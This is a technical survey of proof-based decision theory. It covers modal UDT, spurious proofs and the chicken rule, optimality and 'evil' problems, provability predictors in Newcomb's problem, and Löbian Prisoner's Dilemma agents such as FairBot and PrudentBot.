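This version does not need a hypothetical device, because an arithmetical formula does not have to be computable. However, this does not make the agent any easier to run. The original construction also covers only two actions and does not handle uncertainty about the world.

Slepnev later restated the whole idea in GL. In the smallest case there is one action sentence A and one desired outcome o, and the agent's rule is

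A ↔ □(A → o).

That is, the agent makes A true if and only if PA proves that A would bring about o. The fixed-point theorem gives a unique solution for each of these choices of o:

| Outcome o | Solution for A | Is A true? | Is o true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (always true) | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ (always false) | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

The outcome comes true in every case except the one where it is impossible. When o is ⊥ or ¬A, the rule reduces to A ↔ □¬A, the equation already solved with the linear model.

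With more actions and outcomes, the agent looks for the best outcome that it can prove to follow from some action. Fallenstein writes the procedure as a loop:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
  for each action a:
    if PA proves "if the agent takes a, this outcome follows", take a
take a default action
```

This is the standard form of the proof-based agent, which the literature calls modal UDT. It has no separate chicken rule because the order of the search already protects it from spurious proofs. If the agent proves that action a leads to some outcome and then takes a, the "if" part of the conditional is true, so the outcome follows as long as PA is sound. A spurious proof therefore can't lead the agent to expect more than it gets. A spurious proof of a bad outcome does no harm either, because the loop reaches the better outcomes first. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov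 model of UDT* uses the same argument for an agent that proves lower bounds on its payoff. In Newcomb's problem, that agent eventually proves that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000, and by soundness it then receives at least that much.

The loop can still find spurious proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, if the loop tries the $10 bill before the $5 bill, PA proves that the agent takes the $10. PA then also proves that taking the $5 would pay $10. The agent already has the best outcome, so this spurious proof doesn't change its choice.

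### Where the chicken rule falls short

Benson-Tilsen shows that, for his class of agents, something like the chicken rule is unavoidable. His agents know their search order and face a world in which the payoff depends only on the action. He proves that the choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first entry in each action's list. If every list begins with a symbol ∞ that ranks above all real payoffs, the agent always gets the best payoff available. If it proved A() ≠ a, it would keep ∞ for a and act on a false theorem, which soundness rules out. Beginning every list with the highest possible payoff also works, and Fallenstein's loop in effect does this. No other search order guarantees the best result for every assignment of payoffs to actions.

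He is not happy with this conclusion. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the chicken rule. The rule also puts the agent at a disadvantage when its payoff depends on whether its reasoning is consistent, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

Fallenstein found a different weakness, which concerns what the conditionals are about. In the table for Newcomb's problem, the agent two-boxes only at world 1, where PA proves that it does not two-box. This holds generally for actions that the agent does not in fact take. PA evaluates "if the agent took action a" by looking at worlds where the agent takes a, and the agent takes a there only because the chicken rule, explicit or implicit, makes it do so. Normally this is harmless, because U pays for the action and ignores what is provable. Fallenstein designed a problem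 in which it matters:

- Action 2 always pays $5.
- Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays $0.

A program that just returns 1 gets $10, because PA, if consistent, does not prove that it returns something else. The proof-based agent takes action 2 and gets $5. At world 0 PA proves everything, so the agent acts on the first conditional it tries, "if I take action 1, I get $10". But PA also proves there that the agent does not take action 1, so the payoff is $0. At world 1 the agent can no longer prove that conditional, because it is false at world 0. It can prove "if I take action 2, I get $10", which holds at world 0 because the agent does not take action 2 there, so it takes action 2. At later worlds it takes action 2 because it can prove that this pays $5. The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where the payoff is $0, so PA proves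 "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0".

The optimality theorems for proof-based agents do not cover this problem, because the payoff depends on what is provable as well as on the action. Fallenstein's main concern was with using such conditionals to analyze other algorithms, for example to work out what a program would have received if it had acted differently. The chicken rule protects only the agent that follows it. If the program's code just returns 2, PA proves that it does not return 1, and so PA proves, for every possible payoff, that if the program returns 1, it receives that payoff.

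To detect such failures, Fallenstein had suggested trusting the conditionals only if PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. The program that just returns 2 fails this test. So does the proof-based agent in a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, because PA cannot settle what either action pays. In Fallenstein's own problem, however, the agent passes, because PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, $0 for action 1 and $5 for action 2. An observer who relied on the test would conclude that the agent had chosen well.

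Stronger axioms solve this particular problem. A proof-based agent that reasons in PA+1 disregards world 0, proves that action 1 pays $10, and takes that action. But the problem returns if the payoff for action 1 depends on what PA+1 proves instead of what PA proves.

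## Problems where only the action counts: when proof search finds the best choice

In 2014 Fallenstein proved that for every problem in which the payoff depends only on the action, there are true axioms that, added to PA, lead a proof-based agent to the best outcome any agent could get. The theorem adapts an earlier result by Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares about agents that search only proofs up to a fixed length.

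The optimality theorem needs a standard for "best". In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) want a procedure that identifies the best action available to an agent, given a description of the agent and its environment. They point out that this requires a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which does not yet exist. The theorem avoids this difficulty by comparing the agent with other agents placed in the same problem.

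### Problems and decision theories as formulas

Fallenstein represents an agent with m available actions as a list of formulas without sentence letters, A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. A similar list, U₁, …, Uₙ, describes the outcomes, ranked from best to worst.

A modal decision problem is a list of outcome formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) in which the letters a = a₁, …, aₘ are placeholders for the agent. Once an agent is filled in, the formulas determine the outcome. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent in advance, let a₁ stand for one-boxing and a₂ for two-boxing. The agent gets $1,000,000 if a₁ holds and $1,000 if a₂ holds. The other two payoffs, $1,001,000 and nothing, would require a₁ and a₂ to both be true, which is impossible.

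A modal decision theory is a list of action formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), in which u stands for the outcomes. Filling in a world determines the agent's action. Every letter u must occur inside a box, so the agent may reason about the world program but not run it. The proof-based agent satisfies this condition because it consults only proofs.

Combining a theory T with a problem P gives a circular definition, since the action depends on the outcomes and the outcomes depend on the action. The condition on boxes makes the circle harmless. In T(P(a)), every a lies inside a box because every u did. By the fixed-point theorem there is then a list A, without letters, such that GL proves

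A ↔ T(P(A)),

and any other solution is provably equivalent to A. The outcome is P(A), which is also unique up to provable equivalence. Every decision theory therefore has exactly one result on every decision problem, so one can ask which theory does better.

### Extensional problems

A problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a ↔ b states that two agents take the same action. In words, it is provable that any two agents that act alike get the same outcome, regardless of how they reached their choice.

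A problem always passes this test if its letters occur only outside boxes, because the condition is then a tautology of propositional logic. Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor is an example. Letters inside boxes can make a problem fail. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. A program that just returns 1 then gets the million. The contrarian agent, with the rule p ↔ ¬□p, also one-boxes but gets nothing. GL lets one swap two formulas inside a box if their equivalence is provable, but PA cannot prove that the formulas for these two agents, ⊤ and ¬□⊥, are equivalent, even though both are true.

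### The optimality theorem

In a provably extensional problem, each action always leads to the outcome that a program that just returns that action would get. The problem therefore amounts to a table with one outcome for each action, although the table may be hard to work out from the problem's formulas. Let φ be the sentence that states this table. The agent runs the usual loop, from the best outcome to the worst, but accepts proofs from PA with φ as an extra axiom. GL can express this because PA + φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ.

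The agent then gets the best outcome in the table:

1. Call the best outcome in the table j, and let i be the first action that leads to it. No agent can do better than j, because every agent takes some action and gets the outcome listed for it.
2. PA + φ proves "if the agent takes i, then j follows". If the agent takes i, it acts like the program that just returns i. By provable extensionality it gets the same outcome as that program, and φ states that this outcome is j.
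3. The loop therefore stops at this proof, unless it has stopped earlier.
4. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof that some action k leads to an outcome at least as good as j. The agent takes k. Since PA is sound and φ is true, the conditional it proved is true, so the agent gets that outcome. By step 1 the outcome cannot be better than j, so it is j.

Extensionality has to be provable because the agent must be able to carry out step 2 in its own formal system. Only step 4 requires soundness, and consistency would not be enough there. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is inconsistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 pays $5. An agent that reasons in the consistent but unsound system PA + □⊥ proves that action 1 pays $10, takes it, and gets nothing.

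### From an answer key to a consistency axiom

The theorem looks less impressive than it is because the axiom φ gives the agent the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens this requirement. On any provably extensional problem, the proof-based agent does at least as well as any given rival decision theory if the agent's axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. By extensionality, the agent can then prove that the same action would bring it the same outcome. The loop stops at that proof or at an earlier one for an outcome at least as good.

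A comment under the post replaces the special axioms with a single consistency axiom. PA+n proves or refutes every letterless formula whose boxes are nested at most n deep, because such a formula keeps its actual truth value from world n onward in the linear model. The payoff table φ is a formula of this kind, so PA+n proves it once n is at least its nesting depth. An agent that reasons in PA+n needs no information about the problem beyond its description. According to another comment, the result also holds for an agent with an explicit chicken rule.

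PA already proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ. It can derive the correct payoff table from the assumption ¬□ⁿ⊥, but if it is consistent it cannot prove that assumption. So when an agent confined to PA gets less than it could on a provably extensional problem, the cause is this limit on what PA can prove, not the agent's rule for choosing. The same rule gets the best outcome once the agent has ¬□ⁿ⊥ as an axiom.

### A problem that defeats PA

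*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a simple case:

- Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it is not.
- Action 2 always pays $5.

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays $10, and otherwise takes action 2. The full loop makes the same choice here. The problem is extensional because its only box is in the statement that PA is consistent, which does not mention the agent. Action 1 is the better choice because PA is consistent.

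| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | false | true | true |
| Agent reasoning in PA | action 1, $0 | action 2, $5 | action 2, $5 |
| Agent reasoning in PA+1 | action 1, $0 | action 1, $10 | action 1, $10 |

The agent that reasons in PA gets $5. One might expect it simply to be unable to tell what action 1 pays, but PA in fact proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0:

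1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays $10.
2. PA can also confirm that the search succeeded. So PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets $10.
3. The agent gets $10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 pays $0.

According to the post, this argument is backwards. It infers from the action that the search succeeded, and from that success that PA is inconsistent. But the search produces the action, and PA's consistency depends on neither. The inference is logically valid but a poor guide to what action 1 would yield.

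Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ rules out world 0, and the agent then proves that action 1 pays $10. If the $10 instead requires ¬□ⁿ⊥, the same calculation shows that the agent gets $5 with any system from PA up to PA+(n−1), and $10 with PA+n. So no single system PA+n is enough for every extensional problem.

### "Evil" problems

A more general construction defeats any modal decision theory. The idea comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post by drnickbone on the forum LessWrong. The post challenges timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. In one of the post's problems, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same two boxes and puts the million in the closed box if that agent one-boxes. A real TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, so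 it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. An agent with a different theory can work out that the closed box is full, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000.

This predictor does not examine the agent who is choosing, so the boxes' contents are the same for everyone and the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. The post contrasts this with a plainly unfair predictor that leaves the closed box empty whenever it detects a TDT agent.

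Fallenstein turned the idea into a theorem about modal decision theories. Given a theory T, the "evil" problem for T gives the second-best outcome to an agent that does what T would do on this very problem, and the best outcome to an agent that does anything else. The definition refers to itself, so it needs the fixed-point theorem again:

1. Let F(a, b) be the problem that gives the best outcome if the actions a and b differ and the second-best if they are the same.
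2. Find B, without letters, such that GL proves B ↔ T(F(B, B)).
3. Define the evil problem as P(a) = F(a, B). Then B ↔ T(P(B)), which is the equation that defines T's action on P. By uniqueness, B is that action.

T therefore matches B and gets the second-best outcome, while a program that just returns some other action gets the best one. Since B contains no letters, a occurs only outside boxes in P, and the problem is provably extensional.

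Suppose the victim is the proof-based agent that reasons in PA and has two actions. It takes action 1 at world 0, action 2 at world 1, and action 1 from world 2 on. So the payoff table for its evil problem gives the best outcome for action 2 and the second-best for action 1. An agent that reasons in PA+2 can prove that the victim takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But the PA+2 agent has its own evil problem, which an agent using some stronger system solves. An agent that used all the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ at once would get the best outcome on every provably extensional problem that GL can express. However, GL cannot express that agent, and a richer language would allow an evil problem for it too.

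### Does the winner choose better, or only know more?

One critic of Fallenstein's result replied that evil problems rely on a computational trick. To win by reasoning, an agent has to work out what the victim does and then do something else, so it must think for longer than the victim. An agent with more time unsurprisingly does better, but that does not show that its decision theory is better. The critic proposed a weaker standard, that a good theory should do at least as well as any competitor whose choice it is told in advance. The improved optimality theorem has this form, except that proofs about the competitor's action and outcome replace being told its choice.

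The critic soon noticed that a variant of drnickbone's problem fails even this standard. In this variant, the predictor simulates the victim after telling it that the competitor takes both boxes. The real victim has the same information. If it copied the competitor, the simulated victim would too, and the closed box would be empty. So it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while the competitor gets $1,001,000. The theorem still holds because it keeps the problem fixed while the agent gains axioms, whereas the variant changes the problem to target the better-informed agent.

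Randomizing does not reliably help either. An agent that flips a coin the predictor cannot foresee escapes the simplest evil problems. But drnickbone describes a game with ten boxes, where the predictor puts $1 million in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, with ties going to the lowest number. Some box always has a probability of 10 percent or less, so a TDT agent wins at most one time in ten. It does best by choosing all ten boxes with equal probability, which puts the money in box 1, and any other agent that can work this out takes box 1 and wins every time.

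A comment under *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a version that treats two theories alike. The predictor flips a fair coin to decide which of them to simulate, and fills the closed box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The average payoffs are

| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| This theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

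If TDT one-boxes and causal decision theory two-boxes, the causal agent gets $501,000 and the TDT agent gets $500,000. But each agent would get $499,000 more by one-boxing than by two-boxing, whatever the other does. As another commenter put it, the causal agent makes a mistake and happens to lose less money by it. Getting more than a rival on the same problem is therefore weak evidence of having chosen well.

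Fallenstein makes a similar point about the evil problem itself. The victim looks bad compared with a different agent put in its place. But if the victim's own algorithm had returned the other action, it seems the victim would still have received the second-best outcome, because the problem would have matched that action too. The objection still limits what optimality theorems can show. No modal decision theory gets the best attainable outcome on every extensional problem, so a guarantee has to let the axioms depend on the problem or compare the agent with something weaker than the best of all possible agents.

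The same difficulty arises in deciding which problems are fair tests of a decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares defend a successor to TDT by its results on "fair problems", where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. They concede that any theory loses if someone punishes agents for using it, and they set such cases aside. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the comparison is neutral even with those cases excluded. He points out that an agent who can already see a million in the box does better by taking both boxes, and that functional decision theory does better only if one also counts how it affects which situations the agent ends up in.

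Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their notion of fairness is informal. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory. Fiona always loses, while an agent named Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. They consider this unfair to Fiona and would compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like Carl. But they know of no principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, and they don't know whether a match always exists.

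## Predictors that fill the box only if a proof exists

Now let the predictor in Newcomb's problem be a provability predictor, which fills the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. With p again standing for "the agent one-boxes", the payoffs are

| | Closed box full (□p) | Closed box empty (¬□p) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes (p) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes (¬p) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

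A predictor that runs the agent allows only two of these payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000. Here the contents of the box depend on whether PA proves that the agent one-boxes (□p), not on whether it does (p). If PA is sound, no agent gets $1,001,000, because PA would have to prove that the agent one-boxes when it actually two-boxes. The most any agent can get is therefore $1,000,000, and a program that just returns "one-box" gets it.

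This problem is not extensional, because the contrarian agent also one-boxes but gets nothing. The optimality proof fails where the agent infers that, if it one-boxes, it gets what a program that always one-boxes gets. That step requires inferring □p from p, which cannot be done in PA in general.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. A predictor with the opposite default fills the box unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes. An agent that one-boxes only if PA is inconsistent would then get $1,001,000. It two-boxes, but PA cannot prove this, so the box is full.

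### How the proof-based agent misses the million

Let the proof-based agent, which searches from the best payoff down, test two-boxing before one-boxing at each payoff. The linear model then gives

| Agent reasoning in PA | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional it acts on | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | one-boxing pays $1,001,000 | one-boxing pays $0 |
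| Action | two-boxes | two-boxes | one-boxes | one-boxes |
| Closed box | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

At world 0, PA proves everything, so the agent two-boxes, acting on the first conditional it tests, and the box is full. At world 1, that conditional is still provable because it holds at world 0, so the agent two-boxes again. But the box is empty because the agent did not one-box at world 0. At world 2, PA proves that the agent does not one-box, because it two-boxed at every lower world. PA therefore proves the spurious conditional that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent one-boxes. From world 3 on, the only provable conditional left is that one-boxing pays $0, so the agent one-boxes and the box is empty.

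The same result follows without the worlds:

1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves the first conditional on the agent's list, and the agent two-boxes. So PA proves that if the agent one-boxes, PA is consistent.
2. Suppose that PA proves that the agent one-boxes. By step 1, PA then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The box is therefore full only if PA is inconsistent.
3. If the agent one-boxes, then PA is consistent by step 1 and the box is empty by step 2. So PA proves that one-boxing pays $0.
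4. Two-boxing pays $1,000 if the box is empty. To prove that the box is empty, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

The agent thus has an exact payoff for the worse action and none for the better one. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent removes this obstacle:

| Agent reasoning in PA+1 | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional it acts on | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | one-boxing pays $1,001,000 | two-boxing pays $1,000 |
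| Action | two-boxes | two-boxes | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Closed box | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent now disregards world 0, the only world where two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so it can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000. Stronger systems PA+n give the same final result. A variant that proves lower bounds instead of exact payoffs gets the $1,000 even in PA, because two-boxing pays at least $1,000 whatever is in the closed box. The payoff of $0 is therefore peculiar to agents that look for exact payoffs, though none of the agents described here, including the lower-bound variant, gets the million.

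The constant one-boxer gets the $1,000,000, but it is a different program from the agent that reasons in PA. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that an optimality result is about whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. The agent that reasons in PA also one-boxes, but it gets $1,000,000 less than the constant one-boxer. If we hold fixed what PA proves about it, two-boxing would have gained it only $1,000. To get the million it would have to be a different program, and whether it should rewrite itself as one is a separate question.

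### Testing one-boxing first

The agent's action at world 0 depends only on which conditional comes first in its search. If it tests one-boxing before two-boxing at each payoff, the calculation for PA becomes

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | one-boxes | two-boxes | two-boxes | one-boxes | default action |
| Closed box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
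| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 or $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes at world 0. Because it did not two-box there, the conditional "two-boxing pays $1,001,000" is provable at world 1, and the agent two-boxes. PA therefore no longer proves at later worlds that the agent one-boxes, and the box is empty from world 2 on. By world 4, one-boxing has paid $1,000,000 at one lower world and $0 at another, while two-boxing has paid $1,001,000 and $1,000. PA cannot prove one definite payoff for either action, so the agent falls back on its default. It gets nothing if the default is one-boxing and $1,000 if it is two-boxing. Stronger axioms do not help, because an agent that reasons in PA+n goes through the same sequence n worlds later.

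The extra $1,000 causes the trouble because it puts an unattainable payoff at the top of the list. Suppose instead that the agent gets only the contents of the closed box, whichever action it takes. The first conditional it tests is then "if I one-box, the box is full", or p → □p. If PA proves p, it also proves □p, and therefore p → □p, so the agent's search succeeds and it one-boxes. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem it proves p, and the agent gets the million. If the agent tests two-boxing first, it two-boxes at world 0, so PA does not prove that it one-boxes, and it gets nothing.

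### Two problems that no modal decision theory wins together

Reordering the search cannot fix this in general. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, found two simple problems that show why. In each, the agent can take action a or action b, and the outcome is either good or bad.

- In problem 1, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In problem 2, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes b.

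A program that always takes action *a* wins problem 1, and one that always takes action *b* wins problem 2. Both are modal decision theories, meaning rules that refer to outcomes only inside the provability operator □. LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory wins both problems.

1. If PA is inconsistent, every statement of the form □φ is true. A modal decision theory depends on the problem only through such statements, so its action is then the same on every problem. PA can prove this.
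2. Suppose that a theory wins both problems. Then PA proves that it takes a in problem 1 and b in problem 2.
3. So PA proves that the theory acts differently in the two problems. By step 1, PA also proves that this can happen only if PA is consistent.
4. PA therefore proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, no theory wins both.

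In the linear model, a theory wins problem 1 only if it takes a at every world, and problem 2 only if it takes b at every world. At world 0, it takes the same action in both. The proof-based agent that tests a first shows this:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | a, good | a, good | a, good |
| Problem 2 | a, good | a, bad | b, bad |

In problem 2 the agent eventually takes the right action, but PA cannot prove that it does.

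This result is harder to dismiss than the "evil" problems because LaVictoire's two problems are the same for every theory, whereas the evil problems refer to the theory they defeat. A strong enough consistency axiom is sufficient on extensional problems, but extra axioms do not help here. An agent that reasons in PA+n still proves everything at world 0, so it still takes the same action there in both problems. Which of the two problems a theory can win depends on what it would do if PA were inconsistent, and that has little to do with how well it reasons. LaVictoire was unhappy that people had begun to call the proof-based agent "modal UDT", because the result shows that it does not do what updateless decision theory is supposed to do.

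The proof relies on the ban on inspecting the problem directly. A program that read the two problem descriptions and returned whichever action the predictor was looking for would win both problems.

### Predictors with stronger axioms

A predictor that reasons in a stronger system can prove more about what the agent does. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* claims that if the predictors in LaVictoire's two problems search for proofs in PA+100, an agent can win both by taking one action if its own proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter also conjectures that, with N actions and one such problem for each action, a single theory could win all N problems if and only if the predictors use PA+(N−1) or a stronger system in the sequence.

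The linear model contradicts this claim for the two problems as LaVictoire stated them. PA+100 proves only what holds at every world from 100 on, so to win both problems, a modal theory would have to take action a in problem 1 and action b in problem 2 at world 100. But its action at world 100 depends only on the outcomes at lower worlds, and these are the same in both problems. PA+100 is inconsistent at every world up to 100, so each predictor finds its proof there and the outcome is good. The theory therefore takes the same action at world 100 in both problems and can't win both.

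The claim can be rescued if the action can be inferred from the payoff. Suppose the good outcome pays $1,000,000 and, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent gets an extra $1,000 for taking the action that the predictor is not looking for. Both predictors use PA+1. A theory takes a if PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, the payoff is $1,000,000", and takes b otherwise. At world 0, it takes a in both problems, which pays $1,000,000 in problem 1 but $1,001,000 in problem 2. The quoted sentence is therefore provable at every world in problem 1 but only at world 0 in problem 2. So the theory takes a at every world in problem 1, and takes b from world 1 on in problem 2. PA+1 excludes world 0, so both predictors find their proofs, and the theory gets $1,000,000 in both problems. With two actions, PA+1 is the threshold that the commenter conjectured.

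LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with enough consistency axioms could forecast a proof-based agent that uses an escalating search. This agent uses PA+1 for its first proof search, PA+2 for its second, and so on, so each search can use the consistency of the systems behind the earlier ones to prove that those searches failed. Suppose the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+m proves about that action, where m is larger than the number of searches. According to the conjecture, PA+m always proves which action the agent takes, and the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the predictor is right.

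*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. In the counterexample to the first part,

- action 2 pays 5,
- action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise.

The agent first looks for a proof that action 1 pays 10. If it found one, it would take action 1, and it would get 10 only if PA+100 had falsely proved that the agent takes action 2. PA+100 is sound, so the search fails. The agent eventually proves that action 2 pays 5, and takes it.

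PA+100 cannot prove that the agent takes action 2. At every world up to 100, PA+100 is inconsistent and proves that the agent takes action 2, so action 1 yields 10 there. The agent's first search therefore succeeds at every world up to 101, and it takes action 1. It switches to action 2 only at world 102, so PA+102 is the first system in the sequence that proves the agent's choice. Replacing PA+100 with PA+102 in the payoffs would not help the predictor, because the agent would then switch at world 104.

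The counterexample to the second part swaps the payoffs for action 1:

- action 2 still pays 5,
- action 1 pays 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise.

To prove that action 1 pays 10, the agent would have to rule out that PA+100 proves it takes action 2. That requires proving that PA+100 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. The proof search therefore fails, and the agent again takes action 2 and gets 5. This time the predictor is right, since the agent takes action 2 at all worlds except a few of the lowest. Even with a correct prediction, the agent does worse than a program that always takes action 1, which gets 10.

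The post suggests a different predictor, which reasons in PA plus every true Π₁ statement. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. "No number codes a proof of φ" is such a statement, so this predictor can prove that each of the agent's failed proof searches fails. PA alone can prove that the successful searches succeed. The predictor can therefore work out the agent's action, but no ordinary program can list the predictor's axioms.

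### FairBot as a predictor

The four payoffs in Newcomb's problem have the same order as those in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one-boxing counts as cooperation by the agent and a full box counts as cooperation by the other player. The agent does best if it alone defects, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst if it alone cooperates. With this mapping, FairBot, the program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, behaves exactly like the provability predictor.

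The proof that two FairBots cooperate therefore also shows that a FairBot in the agent's place gets the million. This agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that the box is full. Its rule is p ↔ □□p, where p is the statement that it one-boxes. At world 0, p is true, and at each later world it is true because it is true at all the worlds below. PA therefore proves that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor fills the box. If the box is always empty, this agent two-boxes and collects $1,000, unlike the constant one-boxer. It relies on a proof about the predictor's action and never calculates what would happen if it two-boxed.

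FairBot also improves on earlier programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory. These two versions would defect against each other because their code differs. CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound, and it does not require its opponent to have the same code. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their formal systems contradict each other. For example, one that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses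 PA+1, because the Löbian argument needs only a part that the two systems share.

FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, this amounts to leaving the $1,000 behind when the closed box is full for everyone. Barasz and colleagues think that regarding this as decent behavior reads too much into the word "cooperate". In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold decides whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital but almost certainly will not, so it formally counts as an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it.

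### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. In Newcomb's problem, the second condition amounts to checking that the box would be empty for a program that always two-boxes, so PrudentBot leaves the $1,000 behind only if the contents of the box depend on the agent.

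Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only the opponent's action toward itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot, the unconditional cooperator. In that case, PA also proves that FairBot's search succeeds and that FairBot cooperates, so the agent's rule gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot. PrudentBot can distinguish the two because it checks how they treat a third program.

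PA is too weak for that check. DefectBot never cooperates, but at world 0 PA proves that it does, so both FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with it there.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true |
| PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with itself | true | true | true |
| A version using PA for both checks cooperates with itself | true | false | false |

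PA+1 excludes world 0, so it proves the statements in the first two rows, while PA does not. The condition about DefectBot therefore holds when PrudentBot plays its own copy. The rule then reduces to q ↔ □q, where q is the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with itself, and q follows by Löb's theorem. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could not prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, and the two copies would defect against each other.

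PrudentBot can use a much stronger system than PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This lets it cooperate with more programs, because some opponents' defection against DefectBot can be proved only in a stronger system. PrudentBot remains unexploitable because it still requires a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it.

### No best modal agent

PrudentBot does not do at least as well as FairBot against every modal agent, although Arbital's *Modal combat* states that it dominates FairBot. The claim does hold when the opponents are limited to CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. One counterexample is a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the program defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects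 too, and both get less than they would from mutual cooperation.

This example is an instance of a general result by Barasz and colleagues. For any two modal agents that do not always act alike, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. Barasz and colleagues doubt that an agent would meet a TrollBot outside a contrived example, but they have no formal criterion that excludes such opponents.

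Another obstacle is that modal agents respond only to an opponent's provable behavior. JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with one particular copy of FairBot. A program that recognized this copy's source code could cooperate with it, defect against JustBot, and still receive JustBot's cooperation. No modal agent can do this, because PA proves that JustBot and FairBot behave alike toward every opponent.

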